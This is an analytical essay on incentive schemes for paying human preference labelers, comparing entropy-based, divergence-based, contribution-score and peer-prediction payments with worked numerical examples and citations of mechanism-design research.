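Under the second rule, even someone who flips a coin earns more than an honest reader.

The two rules give honest labelers the same number of points on average. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information and a measure of uncertainty coupled if the expected amount of information always equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Kullback-Leibler divergence and entropy are coupled, as are squared distance and variance. The averages match because, when a model updates correctly on honest labels, its average probability after the label equals its probability before. Here, the model's probability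 for A starts at 0.8 and averages 0.65 × 0.923 + 0.35 × 0.571 = 0.8 after the label. The second rule gives 0.246 points less than the first for an A and 0.457 more for a B, and these differences cancel at the honest frequencies of 65% and 35%. They no longer cancel if a labeler changes how often she writes each answer.

Frankel and Kamenica also give a reason to prefer Kullback-Leibler divergence to the fall in entropy. They call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of a piece of news to someone making a decision. A valid measure is never negative, but the fall in entropy is negative whenever a label leaves the model less certain. They also prove that paying people according to a valid measure is the only scheme that never encourages them to delay revealing what they know.

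In the running example, a reader has a reason to delay her report when the buyer awards points for lower entropy. If she finds B better and reports it at once, she loses 0.263 points. If she lets another honest reader label the pair first, there is a 46% chance that he also writes B, in which case her own B makes the model more certain and earns her 0.095 points. Otherwise she loses 0.331. On average she loses 0.133 by waiting, about half as much as by going first. If the buyer instead awarded points by Kullback-Leibler divergence, she would earn 0.194 by reporting at once and 0.154 on average by waiting.

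But this result concerns when people reveal information, and a labeler can also make it up. Her points depend only on her label and the model's earlier prediction, not on what she saw on the page. Any formula that uses only these two inputs has the same problem. If she knows the model's prediction, she can earn the most points by choosing whichever label scores higher, even when she finds the other response better. Only equal points for both labels would remove this incentive to misreport, and she could then earn the same number without reading.

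Hiding the model's prediction changes this somewhat. Suppose the responses appear in random order and a labeler doesn't know which one the model rates higher, but her own conclusion matches the model's 65% of the time. If points are given for lower entropy, she gains 0.123 points on average by reporting honestly and loses 0.055 by reporting the opposite. The rule is now in effect a form of agreement scoring, with the model as her peer. It has the same weakness, since someone who always picks the longer response agrees with this model every time and earns 0.331. If points are given for Kullback-Leibler divergence, hiding the prediction makes matters worse. She expects 0.123 for an honest report and 0.156 for the opposite, so she scores higher by reading carefully and then reporting the opposite of what she concludes.

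Awarding points by Kullback-Leibler divergence also lets labelers earn points by moving the model back and forth. One labeler writes B, which lowers the probability of A from 80% to 57.1%, and earns 0.194 points. The next writes A, which returns the probability to 80%, and earns 0.168. Together they have earned 0.362 points for leaving the model where it started, and other labelers can repeat the cycle indefinitely. Awarding points for lower entropy prevents this, because the A label regains exactly what the B label lost. The total for one pair can never exceed the model's initial uncertainty of 0.722 bits.

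A score that rewards labelers for reading the responses therefore needs information that depends on those responses and that the labeler doesn't control, such as other people's labels held out from training.

### The luck of the assignment

Even among honest labelers, points per bit would depend heavily on which pairs the software happened to give them. The table shows what each label earns for different values of the model's starting probability that A is better, with labeler accuracy fixed at 75%.

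| Model's probability for A | Honest average | Lower entropy: A / B | Size of change: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.189 | 0.189 / 0.189 | 0.189 / 0.189 |
| 80% | 0.123 | 0.331 / −0.263 | 0.085 / 0.194 |
| 95% | 0.037 | 0.161 / −0.288 | 0.022 / 0.079 |

A reader with a batch of even pairs earns five times as many points as an equally good reader whose pairs are at 95%. On even pairs she also earns the same points whichever answer she writes, so she gets no reward for reading the most valuable pairs. Points also depend on the order in which people label a pair. When several readers in turn write A on the same 80% pair, the first earns 0.331 points for lower entropy, the second 0.212 and the third 0.104, although they did the same work.

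A worker's score still depends partly on luck when it measures accuracy instead of entropy. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (Chen, Lin and Zhou, 2014) considers a buyer who has five labels on three items, takes the majority answer on each, and can afford one more label. Suppose a worker is right 80% of the time. On an item with one label each way, her label raises expected accuracy by 0.3. On an item with two matching labels, it changes nothing, because she can't overturn them. On an item with a single correct label, it lowers expected accuracy by 0.1, because she can only confirm the right answer or create a tie. A worker paid by the improvement would be penalized there for honest, competent work. Chen, Lin and Zhou use the calculation only to choose the next item, and they assume a fixed payment per label.

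The buyer could correct for luck by dividing each payment by the pair's expected information gain, so that honest readers would average one point on every pair. But if the buyer pays for lower entropy, someone who always confirms the model's prediction would average 2.7 points on the 80% pairs and 4.3 on the 95% pairs. The correction would therefore give this strategy the largest advantage where the model is already most certain.

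Another approach is to separate the value of the item from the quality of the person. Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues (2016), in *A Robust UCB Scheme for Active Learning in Regression from Strategic Crowds*, study annotators who estimate numbers, such as house prices, with errors that follow a bell curve. In their model, one label lowers entropy by

½ × log₂(1 + annotator's precision × model's variance on the item),

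where precision is one divided by the variance of the annotator's errors. The number she reports doesn't appear in the formula. She therefore can't increase the fall in entropy by choosing a particular answer, but she shares the credit with the item. An annotator with a precision of 4 on an item with a variance of 0.25 removes half a bit, and so does an annotator with a precision of 1 on an item with a variance of 1. The first is four times as precise, but the buyer couldn't tell this from the bits.

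Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore use entropy to choose items and pay annotators for estimated precision alone. An annotator earns nothing below a minimum precision, and above it her pay rises linearly to a cap. Her pay no longer depends on which items she happens to be assigned, but the scheme estimates precision from the distance between her numbers and the model's predictions, so an annotator who could guess and copy those predictions would look extremely precise. The analysis leaves this out by assuming that precision comes only from effort, and the experiments simulated annotators by adding random errors to known answers.

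If labelers could pick their own pairs, they could seek out high-scoring ones instead of getting them by luck. An honest labeler rewarded per bit would look for pairs to which the model gives even odds, which are also the ones the buyer most wants labeled. A labeler who only wants points for lower entropy would look for pairs on which the model favors one response by about three to one, then confirm the favorite for 0.342 points each, nearly twice what an even pair earns. She would need some idea of the model's predictions, but the length of the responses might be enough to guess them. The buyer can prevent this by assigning the pairs, but would then have to account for the luck of which pairs each labeler gets.

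### Pairs that are hard for the model and for people

These figures are for a reader who is right 75% of the time on every pair. The pairs the model is most uncertain about may not be the most informative if people also find them hard to judge. On an even pair, a reader who is right 60% of the time provides only 0.029 bits. She would have to be right at least about 70% of the time for that pair to provide as much information as an 80% pair does with a reader who is right 75% of the time.

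Some evidence for this comes from security work. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten analysts at a financial company judge whether employees' emails looked suspicious. The analysts saw subject lines, file names and details about the sender, but not the text. Another team, which had read the full emails, supplied the correct answers. Over ten rounds, a model chose which emails the analysts would label, and the analysts rated their confidence in their labels.

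One version of the selection method gave extra weight to emails similar to those the analysts had felt sure about, on the reasoning that a label is most useful when the person is confident but the model is uncertain. Models trained this way scored around 10% higher, on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, than models trained on a selection that ignored the analysts' confidence. As the rounds went on, the method put more weight on the model's uncertainty, and the analysts' confidence fell steadily to about 60%.

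It is less clear whether their labels also got worse. Among the more skilled analysts, correct labels declined significantly across rounds in a trend test, but the correlation between round and correct labels was weak and not significant. The less skilled analysts improved slightly, if anything. Chung and colleagues did not directly compare accuracy on emails the model found easy and hard, so tiredness or boredom could also explain a decline. Results from ten people judging emails they couldn't fully read are also only a rough guide to how people compare AI responses.

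Confidence was also an unreliable substitute for accuracy. Analysts who felt more confident tended to give fewer correct labels, because the less skilled ones were overconfident. A buyer who used self-reported confidence to assign the hard pairs might therefore choose the wrong people.

Payment per bit would hide this problem, because it depends on the accuracy set in the model rather than people's actual accuracy. Suppose readers are right only 55% of the time on even pairs, but the model is still set to 75%. Each label then moves the model's probability from 50% to 75% or 25%, and the labeler earns 0.189 points. The label carries less than 0.01 bits of information, so the buyer pays for certainty that the label doesn't justify.

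## Paying for how well a label predicts other labels

A labeler can earn points for reducing the model's uncertainty without reading what she labels, because those points depend only on her label and the model's earlier prediction. A contribution score also depends on other people's labels, which she can't see or change. The buyer keeps those labels out of training and gives her points if her label improves the model's predictions of them.

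### Scoring a forecast

Contribution scores build on proper scoring rules, which economists and statisticians use to grade probability forecasts. A rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by stating the probability she believes. Under the logarithmic rule, her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome.

Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If she says so, she expects

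0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) = −0.881.

Her expected score is −1.103 if she says 90% and −1 if she says 50%. Scores are never above zero, and only a forecaster who was certain and right gets zero. Misstating her belief lowers her expected score by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the belief and the stated forecast, which is zero only when the two are equal.

A labeler writes A or B instead of a probability, so the model makes the forecast for her. It predicts a peer's label on the same pair, first without her label and then with it. Her contribution score is

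log₂ P(peer's label, given her label) − log₂ P(peer's label).

The second term is the same whatever she reports, so subtracting it doesn't change which report is best. The subtraction makes the score zero when a label doesn't change the prediction.

### What each report earns

In the running example, an honest peer writes A with probability 0.65 under the model. This probability rises to 0.712 if the labeler writes A and falls to 0.536 if she writes B. Her score depends on both her label and the peer's.

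| | Peer wrote A | Peer wrote B |
|---|---|---|
| She reports A | +0.131 | −0.279 |
| She reports B | −0.279 | +0.408 |

Two Bs score three times as much as two As because the model gave B a lower probability. A reader who finds B has an expected score of 0.464 × 0.408 − 0.536 × 0.279 = 0.040 bits for reporting B. The next table gives her expected score in every case.

| | Reports A | Reports B |
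|---|---|---|
| Found A better | +0.012 | −0.081 |
| Found B better | −0.060 | +0.040 |

Honesty is best in both rows, because an honest label brings the model's forecast of the peer into line with the reader's own belief. People who don't read lose points on average when their peers are honest. Always writing A averages −0.013 and always writing B averages −0.039, while an honest reader averages 0.022.

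These differences are small compared with the random variation in scores. One score typically differs from the average by about 0.25, so an honest reader would have to label roughly 530 pairs before her average was two standard errors above zero. The buyer can reduce the noise by holding out more labels on each pair. With two held-out peers, the honest average is 0.041. With a very large group, whose labels together practically reveal which response is better, it is 0.123 and about 90 pairs would be enough, but the buyer would have to pay the whole group to label every pair.

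The average of 0.123 is the information gain from one label. With such a large group, a reader who honestly reports A has an expected score of 0.085 bits, and one who honestly reports B has an expected score of 0.194. The buyer would pay the same amounts under Kullback-Leibler divergence. Under that rule, a reader who found A but reported B would also earn 0.194, but here that reader's expected score is −0.364.

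### Agreement and uncertainty in one number

The honest average of 0.022 bits is the mutual information between the two labels, or how much one tells the model about the other. There are two ways to calculate it. One begins by rewriting the score as

log₂ [ P(both labels) / (P(her label) × P(peer's label)) ].

Two honest readers both write A on 46.25% of pairs. If their labels were unrelated, they would do so on 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25%. The score for two As is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of these percentages, which is 0.131. As under correlated agreement, labelers earn points for combinations that occur more often than chance, but the number of points now depends on how surprising the match is.

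The other calculation uses entropy. Uncertainty about the peer's label is 0.934 bits before the model has the first label and 0.912 bits on average afterward. The difference is again 0.022 bits.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, show that both ideas are present in every single score as well as in the average. They study scores for whole datasets, and an appendix splits the score into three divergences. Applied to two labels, the formula is

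score = (change from the starting prediction to the prediction with both labels) − (distance from the prediction with her label alone to the prediction with both) − (distance from the prediction with the peer's label alone to the prediction with both).

Here the model predicts which response is better. If both labelers write B, the probability that A is better falls from 80% to 31%, a change of 0.816 bits. Either label alone would have lowered it to 57%, which is 0.204 bits from the joint prediction. The score is 0.816 − 0.204 − 0.204 = 0.408. If one labeler writes A and the other B, the labels cancel and the probability stays at 80%. The first term is then zero, and subtracting the two distances, 0.111 and 0.168, gives a score of −0.279. A labeler earns a lot only if her label and her peer's change the prediction substantially and in the same direction.

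### Why the model's own certainty isn't enough

A labeler can game a score based on how much information her data provides about the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as the same paper explains in another appendix. Such a score would not require held-out labels. The natural measure is the divergence between the probability distributions over the parameters before and after the model receives the data. Some possible dataset scores highest on this measure, and anyone can submit it regardless of what she has observed. In the running example, that dataset consists entirely of Bs.

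The appendix compares this with grading a forecaster against an outcome drawn from her own forecast. If she gives rain a 70% chance, the grader draws "rain" with 70% probability and scores her on the result. Her expected score is then the negative of her forecast's entropy, so she does best by claiming certainty, however little she knows. An information score based on the parameters alone has the same defect, because it measures the data against the beliefs that the data produced.

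Held-out data supplies an outcome from elsewhere. If a labeler sends the same fixed dataset every time, her average score falls short of the honest average by

average divergence between the forecast from the true data and the forecast from the fixed data,

which can't be negative. For someone who always writes B in the running example, the shortfall is 0.061 bits, the difference between 0.022 and −0.039. A more general result, the data processing inequality, covers anything a labeler might do to her data without learning more about the responses, such as altering labels or dropping some of them. None of it can raise the mutual information with the held-out data. The result assumes that she can't see the held-out labels, since otherwise she could choose her reports to fit them.

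### Markets for improving a model

Contribution scores have a predecessor in prediction markets. Under a market scoring rule, people take turns changing a shared forecast, and each person's profit is how much her change improved the forecast's score. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, extended this from forecasts to machine learning models. They wanted an alternative to contests such as the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to the first team to improve predictions of film ratings by 10%. A 9.9% improvement earned nothing, and teams had good reason to keep their methods secret.

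In their mechanism, the organizer posts a model w and anyone can replace it with a changed model w′. When trading ends, the organizer reveals test data X and settles every change by the formula

profit = L(w; X) − L(w′; X),

where L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the data. A participant who knows how the test data is distributed makes the most by moving to the model with the lowest expected loss. If L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the held-out labels, the profit is a contribution score. The difference for labelers is that they would submit only labels, and the buyer's software would calculate the change.

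When the buyer adds up all the profits, the intermediate models cancel out:

total paid = L(first model; X) − L(last model; X).

The buyer pays only for the improvement he received, so labelers can't profit by moving the model back and forth, as they could under payment by Kullback-Leibler divergence. He can also calculate the maximum total payment in advance. For one held-out label in the running example, it is log₂(1/0.35) = 1.51 bits, the payment for raising the predicted probability of B from 0.35 to 1 when the peer did write B.

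Individual participants can lose money, though, so Abernethy and Frongillo require each of them to deposit enough to cover their largest possible loss. They suggest a pool of vouchers for people reluctant to risk their own money. A company that hires labelers by the task could hardly ask them for a deposit.

### Payment by influence

Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019), in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, pay for single data points in a similar way. A point's influence is the amount by which the test loss would rise if the buyer removed the point and trained the model again:

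influence = loss without the point − loss with the point.

They prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if contributors believe their observations are right on average, though not exact. In that case, a contributor can expect to move the model toward the truth only by reporting what she observed.

The calculation would require a buyer with 100,000 labels to train the model 100,000 more times, leaving out one label each time. Influence functions avoid this by estimating how the fitted parameters would shift if one point counted slightly less. The standard estimate averages zero across the training data, which is a problem for payment, so Richardson and colleagues add a second-order term. This cut the typical error from 1.6% of the true influence to 0.01% on data about red wine quality, and from 16% to 0.3% on crime statistics. These simulations used linear regression, which is far simpler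 than a reward model. A buyer could limit the calculation to the output head, but that would leave out the labels' effect on the rest of the model.

Their analysis also shows how much depends on the source of the test data. Let p be the share of honest reports, while the other contributors follow some habit that takes no effort. If the buyer has an independent test set, a report based on the habit always has negative expected influence and an honest one always has positive influence. If he draws the test set from the same reports, honest reports earn more only when

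p > ½ + (error of the honest model − error of the habit model) / 2r,

where each error is what remains after a model has fitted that kind of report as well as it can, and r is the average squared gap between the two models' predictions. A lazy habit is often easier to predict than careful judgment. If the honest model's error is 0.2, the habit model's is zero and r is 0.5, at least 70% of reports must be honest. Labelers who all choose the longer response would be easy for a model to fit, so a buyer who suspects this habit should collect the held-out labels from people he has reason to trust.

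Even with an independent test set, honest people earn little when most of their colleagues are honest too. In the same model, an honest report earns an amount proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the share of reports that are honest. It earns 25 times as much when half the reports are honest as when 90% are, because most of its value comes from correcting bad reports.

### Paying several people who each hold data

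A buyer may have no trusted test set at all. Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, therefore score each person's dataset against everyone else's. They adapt a payment that Kong and Schoenebeck had devised in 2018 for two forecasters. If θ stands for the unknown truth that connects the datasets, the score is

log of the sum, over every possible θ, of P(θ, given her data) × P(θ, given the others' data) / P(θ).

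In the running example, θ has two possible values, "A is better" and "B is better". If the labeler and her peer both write B, the sum is 0.571²/0.8 + 0.429²/0.2 = 1.327, and its base-2 logarithm is again 0.408. The buyer needs only the model's beliefs about θ after each dataset, not how often people produce each possible dataset.

For a model with many parameters, the sum over every possible θ is usually too large to calculate. *Proper Dataset Valuation* gives a shortcut that uses any single value of θ:

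score = log [ P(θ, given hers) × P(θ, given the others') / (P(θ) × P(θ, given both)) ].

With θ as "A is better", this is 0.571 × 0.571 / (0.8 × 0.308) = 1.327, as before. The buyer has to train three models, one on her data, one on the held-out data and one on both, which is practical when the models are small.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium under the 2020 rule, but some false reports may earn as much as the truth. When θ is the share of people who would say yes to something, as with a preference between two responses, a false dataset that leads to different beliefs about θ always earns strictly less. When θ is the average of measurements with a known spread, the rule pays less for copied or withheld data but may not pay less for other changes.

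Logarithms also have no lower limit. If the model gives a peer's label a 35% chance and a bad report lowers this to one in a thousand, the labeler loses 8.5 bits, and if the chance falls to zero her loss is infinite. The 2020 rule keeps pay between zero and a maximum by finding the lowest and highest possible scores, L and R, and rescaling:

payment = (budget / number of people) × (score − L) / (R − L).

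Rescaling doesn't change which report earns the most, but it gives money to people who contribute nothing. Possible scores in the running example range from −0.279 to 0.408. If the buyer rescales them to payments between zero and a dollar per label, an honest reader averages 44 cents, and someone who always writes A without reading averages 39 cents. Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge that a person with no real data can submit invented data and still be paid, and that someone with many fake accounts can do this many times over. They trace the problem to the promise that nobody will ever owe money. Under this rule, a buyer who keeps that promise can't also make guessing worthless.

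A second version of the mechanism, for buyers who collect data every day, doesn't need limits on the score set in advance. It compares a person's data from one day with other people's data from the same day and from the next day, and pays her more when her data is more closely related to the same-day data than to the next-day data. The next-day comparison serves as a baseline, as different pairs do in correlated agreement. The formula bounds every payment regardless of the data, but people have to wait a day for their money.

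### A better-informed labeler in place of the truth

In all these designs, somebody has to supply the labels that serve as the standard. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), takes the standard from the market itself. People arrive one at a time, see all earlier predictions and report a probability. After each report the market ends with some fixed probability, so that if this is 5%, the average market has 20 reports. The last person's prediction then stands in for the truth. If the last prediction gives A a probability z, someone who changed the forecast from p to p′ earns

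z × log₂(p′/p) + (1 − z) × log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

Suppose a reader in the running example finds B better and lowers the probability that A is better from 80% to 57.1%. She earns 0.94 bits if the last prediction gives a 10% probability that A is better, and loses 0.44 bits if it gives 97%.

If the last person saw her report and trusts it, she could gain by misleading him. But if he hadn't seen it and knew no more than she does, his prediction would tend toward what everyone believed at the start, and she would shade her own report in that direction. Srinivasan and colleagues deal with both problems by having the last person learn from enough other people who report after her. His prediction is then close to the truth, and one misleading report can hardly move it. The last few people before him have too few others in between for this to work, so they get a flat fee.

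Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium at every stage of the market if everyone trusts that earlier reports were honest. The proof assumes that participants start with the same beliefs, update them correctly, care only about expected earnings and make independent errors. The market also needs a large pool of informed people.

Everyone can see the current prediction, but a person who repeats it earns zero because they haven't improved on it. If everyone does this, the whole group earns nothing. The group can still earn a little by colluding. If they agree beforehand to jump from 80% to 99% and stay there, the first person earns 0.26 bits and the others earn zero. Collusion is therefore much less attractive than it is under plain agreement.

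There is little evidence yet about how people behave under these payments. Srinivasan and colleagues report that few experiments have tested paying people when there is no known answer, and that the results were mixed and depended on details such as whether an uninformative equilibrium existed. One study they cite, a 2021 paper by Karger and others, is about reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for closely predicting the forecasts of another group. With a contribution score, by contrast, people only give a label, and the model predicts their peers' labels.

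### A test on preference data

*Proper Dataset Valuation* includes a test on preference pairs from Skywork's collection, mostly machine-written responses to technical questions. The researchers held out 5,000 pairs and chose training sets of 5,000 pairs from the rest in one of three ways, by spreading their choices evenly over different kinds of examples, by picking very similar examples, or by picking at random. They calculated each set's mutual information score with the held-out pairs and trained a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters on each set. They then tested the models on the held-out pairs and on people's votes in 18 Reddit communities.

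| Training pairs | Mutual information score | Accuracy on Reddit votes | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 40.97 | 57.60% | 92.16% |
| Very similar | 25.80 | 57.12% | 92.61% |
| Random | 40.49 | 57.48% | 92.24% |

The set of similar pairs did best on the held-out pairs and worst on Reddit, and the mutual information score ranked it last. The researchers conclude that the score predicts how well a reward model will do on unfamiliar material. The evidence for this is weak, because the accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point and the paper gives no margins of error. With only three sets, a score unrelated to accuracy would also produce the right order one time in six.

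The clearer result comes from three image datasets. The researchers corrupted some labels and then removed the bad examples, which raised both the mutual information score and the accuracy on test images. They also removed good examples until an irrelevant feature, such as the background color, was as common in the training images as in the test images. Accuracy rose again, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, so a buyer who paid for test accuracy would have rewarded people for discarding good data. The mutual information score, however, fell on all three datasets.

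The two experiments show that the score can distinguish better from worse selections of data, which is useful to a buyer comparing suppliers. Neither involved labelers or payments, so they don't show that people label more carefully when their pay depends on the score.

### When the model is wrong

The incentive to be honest depends on the model's forecasts. In the running example, the model has learned that the longer response wins 80% of the time, so a labeler who always picks it adds no information and averages −0.013 against honest peers. This holds even if the software shows the responses in random order, where correlated agreement paid the same habit more than honest reading. The buyer doesn't have to anticipate the habit, provided that the model has learned it.

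Now suppose the order is random and the model hasn't yet learned anything about length. It gives each response a 50% chance and predicts that two readers will agree 62.5% of the time. Every match then adds 0.322 bits to a reader's score, and every mismatch subtracts 0.415. An honest reader averages 0.046 bits, but someone who always picks the longer response averages 0.064, because she matches honest readers more often than they match one another. The contribution score has become a form of plain agreement. It will reward any habit that helps predict peers' labels and that the model hasn't learned, and there are many such habits early in a project.

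The model's estimate of the readers' accuracy can also be wrong. If the developer sets it to 95% when readers are right 75% of the time, the model updates too much on every label, and honest readers lose an average of 0.29 bits per pair. They would lose even more by misreporting, so honesty is still their best choice if they stay, but they would probably quit.

A labeler may have information about her peers that the model lacks. Suppose 70% of people sincerely prefer the brief response, but the model assigns equal probability to that split and to its reverse. Someone who prefers the detailed response and knows she is in the minority expects to earn −0.11 bits for reporting her preference and 0.07 bits for reporting the opposite. Once the model has learned the split, both reports earn zero. She then has no reason to hide her preference, but no labeler earns anything for reading the two responses.

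If all the labelers agree to write B, their earnings depend on whether the buyer updates the model. If he keeps the original forecasts, each labeler would earn 0.408 bits per pair, 18 times the honest average. If he refits the model to their labels, it will predict B every time and they will earn nothing. A fixed model is therefore safe only if the held-out labels come from people outside the group.

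The designs that use whole datasets have a similar weakness. Chen, Shen and Zheng assume that datasets are related only through θ, and they warn that this won't hold for every choice of θ. If two labelers share a taste for bullet points and θ doesn't include it, their labels will predict each other unusually well and both labelers will be paid more. To remedy this, the buyer can include in the model any such features he can identify. *Proper Dataset Valuation* adds that estimates of mutual information are very sensitive to the model's prior, although the ranking of datasets is not. A ranking is enough for choosing between suppliers, but a buyer who pays a fixed amount per bit needs accurate estimates.

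### Who gets the credit

As with points for lower entropy, the first of several matching labels on a pair earns the most. If the held-out peer wrote A, the first labeler to write A earns 0.131 bits and the second earns 0.050. The difference is much smaller on average, with the first honest reader expecting 0.022 bits and the second 0.019.

Across a whole project the decline is steeper. In the regression model that Richardson and colleagues analyze, the expected influence of a new data point is proportional to

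1 / (initial points + points collected so far)³.

If the buyer starts with 500 data points, a contributor who arrives after 500 more have been added earns an eighth as much as the first contributor for equally good data. The researchers regard this as an advantage because it encourages people to contribute early, when data improves the model more. A labeler who joins in the project's third month might disagree, particularly if the company decided when to hire her.

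The buyer could instead use the Shapley value, which averages a person's contribution over every order in which people might have arrived. The two labelers who wrote A would then earn 0.090 each, and the total would not change. But the number of possible orders grows extremely fast (ten people can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders), so a buyer can only estimate the average by sampling orders, and each sampled order requires many rounds of training.

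Scoring labels in batches also saves training, but the total is no longer exact. The buyer can measure how much each label would improve the model from before the batch, but then labels that give the model the same information all get full credit. Or he can train on the whole batch and measure how much worse the model would be without each label, but then those overlapping labels all get little credit. By Richardson and colleagues' formulas, a buyer who starts with 500 points and adds 1,500 more in batches of 100 would overpay by about 23% with the first method and underpay by about 19% with the second. He can correct for this by rescaling the scores.

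A more troublesome case is when labelers' information is valuable only in combination. Suppose a calculation in a response has two steps, each with an even chance of containing a sign error, and two errors would cancel out. One labeler checks the first step and another checks the second. Neither finding alone changes the probability that the final answer is right, but the two together determine whether it is. The first to report earns nothing and the second earns a full bit, so both have a reason to wait.

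Srinivasan and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that people's signals are independent once the truth is known, which makes each additional signal less valuable than the one before. They note that ordinary prediction markets need the same assumption for their guarantee. The assumption is reasonable when labelers all read the same pair and give an overall verdict, as in the running example, where waiting lowers a reader's expected score. It is less reasonable when a buyer divides a long response among specialists. The buyer could then ask for all their reports at once, so that nobody can wait, and score the group as a whole, but he would still have to decide how to divide the points among its members.

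## Adding the two scores together

A buyer who wants both trustworthy labels and a better model might pay for each at once:

points = a × agreement + b × uncertainty reduction.

Agreement is 1 if the labeler's report matches a peer's and 0 otherwise. Uncertainty reduction is the number of bits by which her label reduces the model's uncertainty. The buyer chooses weights a and b for the two scores and adds the weighted scores together. Only the ratio of a to b affects which report earns more.

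### The nearest published schemes

No published scheme appears to pay preference labelers for both agreeing with the group and reducing the model's uncertainty. Some company may do so privately. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes collecting preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process. He adds that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

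The most similar proposal is from Robertson and colleagues, who suggested rewarding less predictable words in the ESP Game. A match on a word would earn −log₂(p) points, where p is the probability their model gave that word. "Red" would earn few points on a picture already labeled "sunset" and "sky", and more on one labeled "face" and "nose". Players would be told that their goal was to outwit the machine. The researchers left tests with real players to future work.

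This rule multiplies agreement by surprise instead of adding them, so a surprising label earns nothing unless it matches. In the running example, a match on A would earn 0.62 points and a match on B 1.51. A reader who finds A better expects 0.442 points for reporting A and 0.437 for reporting B, so honesty is only slightly better. On pairs where the model is 95% sure of A, she expects 0.34 for A and 0.48 for B, so she does better to report B whatever she finds. With only two possible answers, the logarithm rewards the rarer one too much. The peer truth serum rewards a match with 1/p instead, which keeps honesty the best choice in both cases.

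Ghafouri and colleagues propose a weighted sum for preference annotators, but it combines measures of one person's consistency rather than the two scores discussed here. One such measure is whether she gives the same answer when the question is worded differently. The developer would use the total to decide how much her labels count in training, but not how much she is paid.

### Adding a fall in entropy

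The incentives and figures given below for the weighted sum are all calculated from the running example's assumptions, with the other labelers answering honestly. Nobody has measured how labelers respond to such a rule.

Suppose the buyer measures uncertainty reduction by the fall in the model's entropy. A report of A lowers entropy by 0.331 bits, and a report of B raises it by 0.263. With the weights a and b both set to 1, a reader who finds B better expects about 0.20 points for reporting B and 0.87 for reporting A. Reporting honestly therefore lowers her expected score by 0.67 points, compared with 0.07 under agreement alone. No positive weights would make honesty score higher, because both terms favor A.

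The second term can also reward a dishonest label in a batch where agreement alone rewarded honesty. If A is better in 70% of pairs, a labeler who judges B better in a given pair expects 0.0625 more matches from reporting B than from reporting A. But an A label lowers entropy by 0.445 bits more than a B label does, so reporting A gives her the higher expected score once b, the weight on entropy reduction, is more than about 0.14 times a, the weight on agreement.

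### Adding the size of the change

If the buyer uses Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, the second term favors B. In the running example, a B label earns 0.194 bits and an A label earns 0.085, so the labeler gets a fixed bonus of 0.109 × b for writing B instead of A, whatever they read.

A reader who finds B matches her peer 53.6% of the time by reporting A and 46.4% by reporting B. Honesty costs her about 0.071 × a in matches, and the bonus makes up for it if

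0.109 × b > 0.071 × a, or b/a > 0.65.

A reader who finds A matches 71.2% of the time by saying so and 28.8% by reporting B. She stays honest as long as the bonus doesn't outweigh that advantage:

0.109 × b < 0.423 × a, or b/a < 3.87.

Honesty is therefore the best reply when b is between about 0.65 and 3.87 times a. This range applies only to pairs on which the model gives A an 80% chance. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs, with readers still right 75% of the time.

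| Model's probability for A | Bonus for writing B | Bonus that keeps readers honest | Honest range for b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | none needed | any |
| 80% | 0.109 × b | 0.071 × a to 0.423 × a | 0.65 to 3.87 |
| 90% | 0.090 × b | 0.250 × a to 0.464 × a | 2.77 to 5.14 |
| 95% | 0.057 × b | 0.364 × a to 0.483 × a | 6.4 to 8.5 |

The ranges for 80% and 95% do not overlap, so no fixed weights work for both kinds of pair. As the model becomes more confident in A, peers become more likely to write A, so a reader who finds B needs a larger bonus to say so. But the bonus shrinks as the model's confidence rises, because a single label then changes the model's prediction less.

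A buyer who compromises on b = 5a gets both problems. A labeler who can tell the two kinds of pair apart does best by writing B on every 80% pair and A on every 95% pair, without reading any of them.

The buyer could set b separately for each pair, but then he would be choosing the bonus directly and would not need the divergence formula. A natural choice is the bonus that makes always writing A and always writing B equally profitable. At 80%, this bonus is 0.30 × a, because 65% of honest peers write A and 35% write B. An honest reader then earns 0.08 × a more per pair than someone who always gives the same answer, the same advantage she has under correlated agreement.

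### Agreement beyond what the model predicted

A simpler way to get the same bonus is to use the model's prediction as the baseline for agreement:

score = 1 if the reports match − the model's probability that the peer would give that answer.

In the running example, a label of A earns 0.35 points if it matches and loses 0.65 if it doesn't. A label of B earns 0.65 if it matches and loses 0.35 if it doesn't. If peers are honest, a labeler who reads the pair averages 0.08 points, and one who gives a fixed answer, whether A or B, averages zero. Each pair has its own baseline, unlike in correlated agreement.

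The rule is safe only if the baseline matches the reports people are currently making. Suppose the model learned from honest labels and the buyer doesn't update it afterward. If everyone then picks the longer response, the model assigns that answer a 65% probability, but labelers give it every time. Each labeler earns 0.35 points per pair, over four times the honest average. The logarithmic version, which is the contribution score, gives them 0.13 bits, compared with 0.02 for honest readers. Under the subtraction rule, picking the longer response earns more than honest reading once about a quarter of labelers do it.

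If the buyer instead re-estimates the baseline from the current reports, the predicted probability rises to 100% and labelers who share the shortcut earn nothing. When half the labelers take the shortcut, honest readers still average 0.04 points and those taking it average zero. As with the peer truth serum, a baseline estimated from last week's reports is not adequate.

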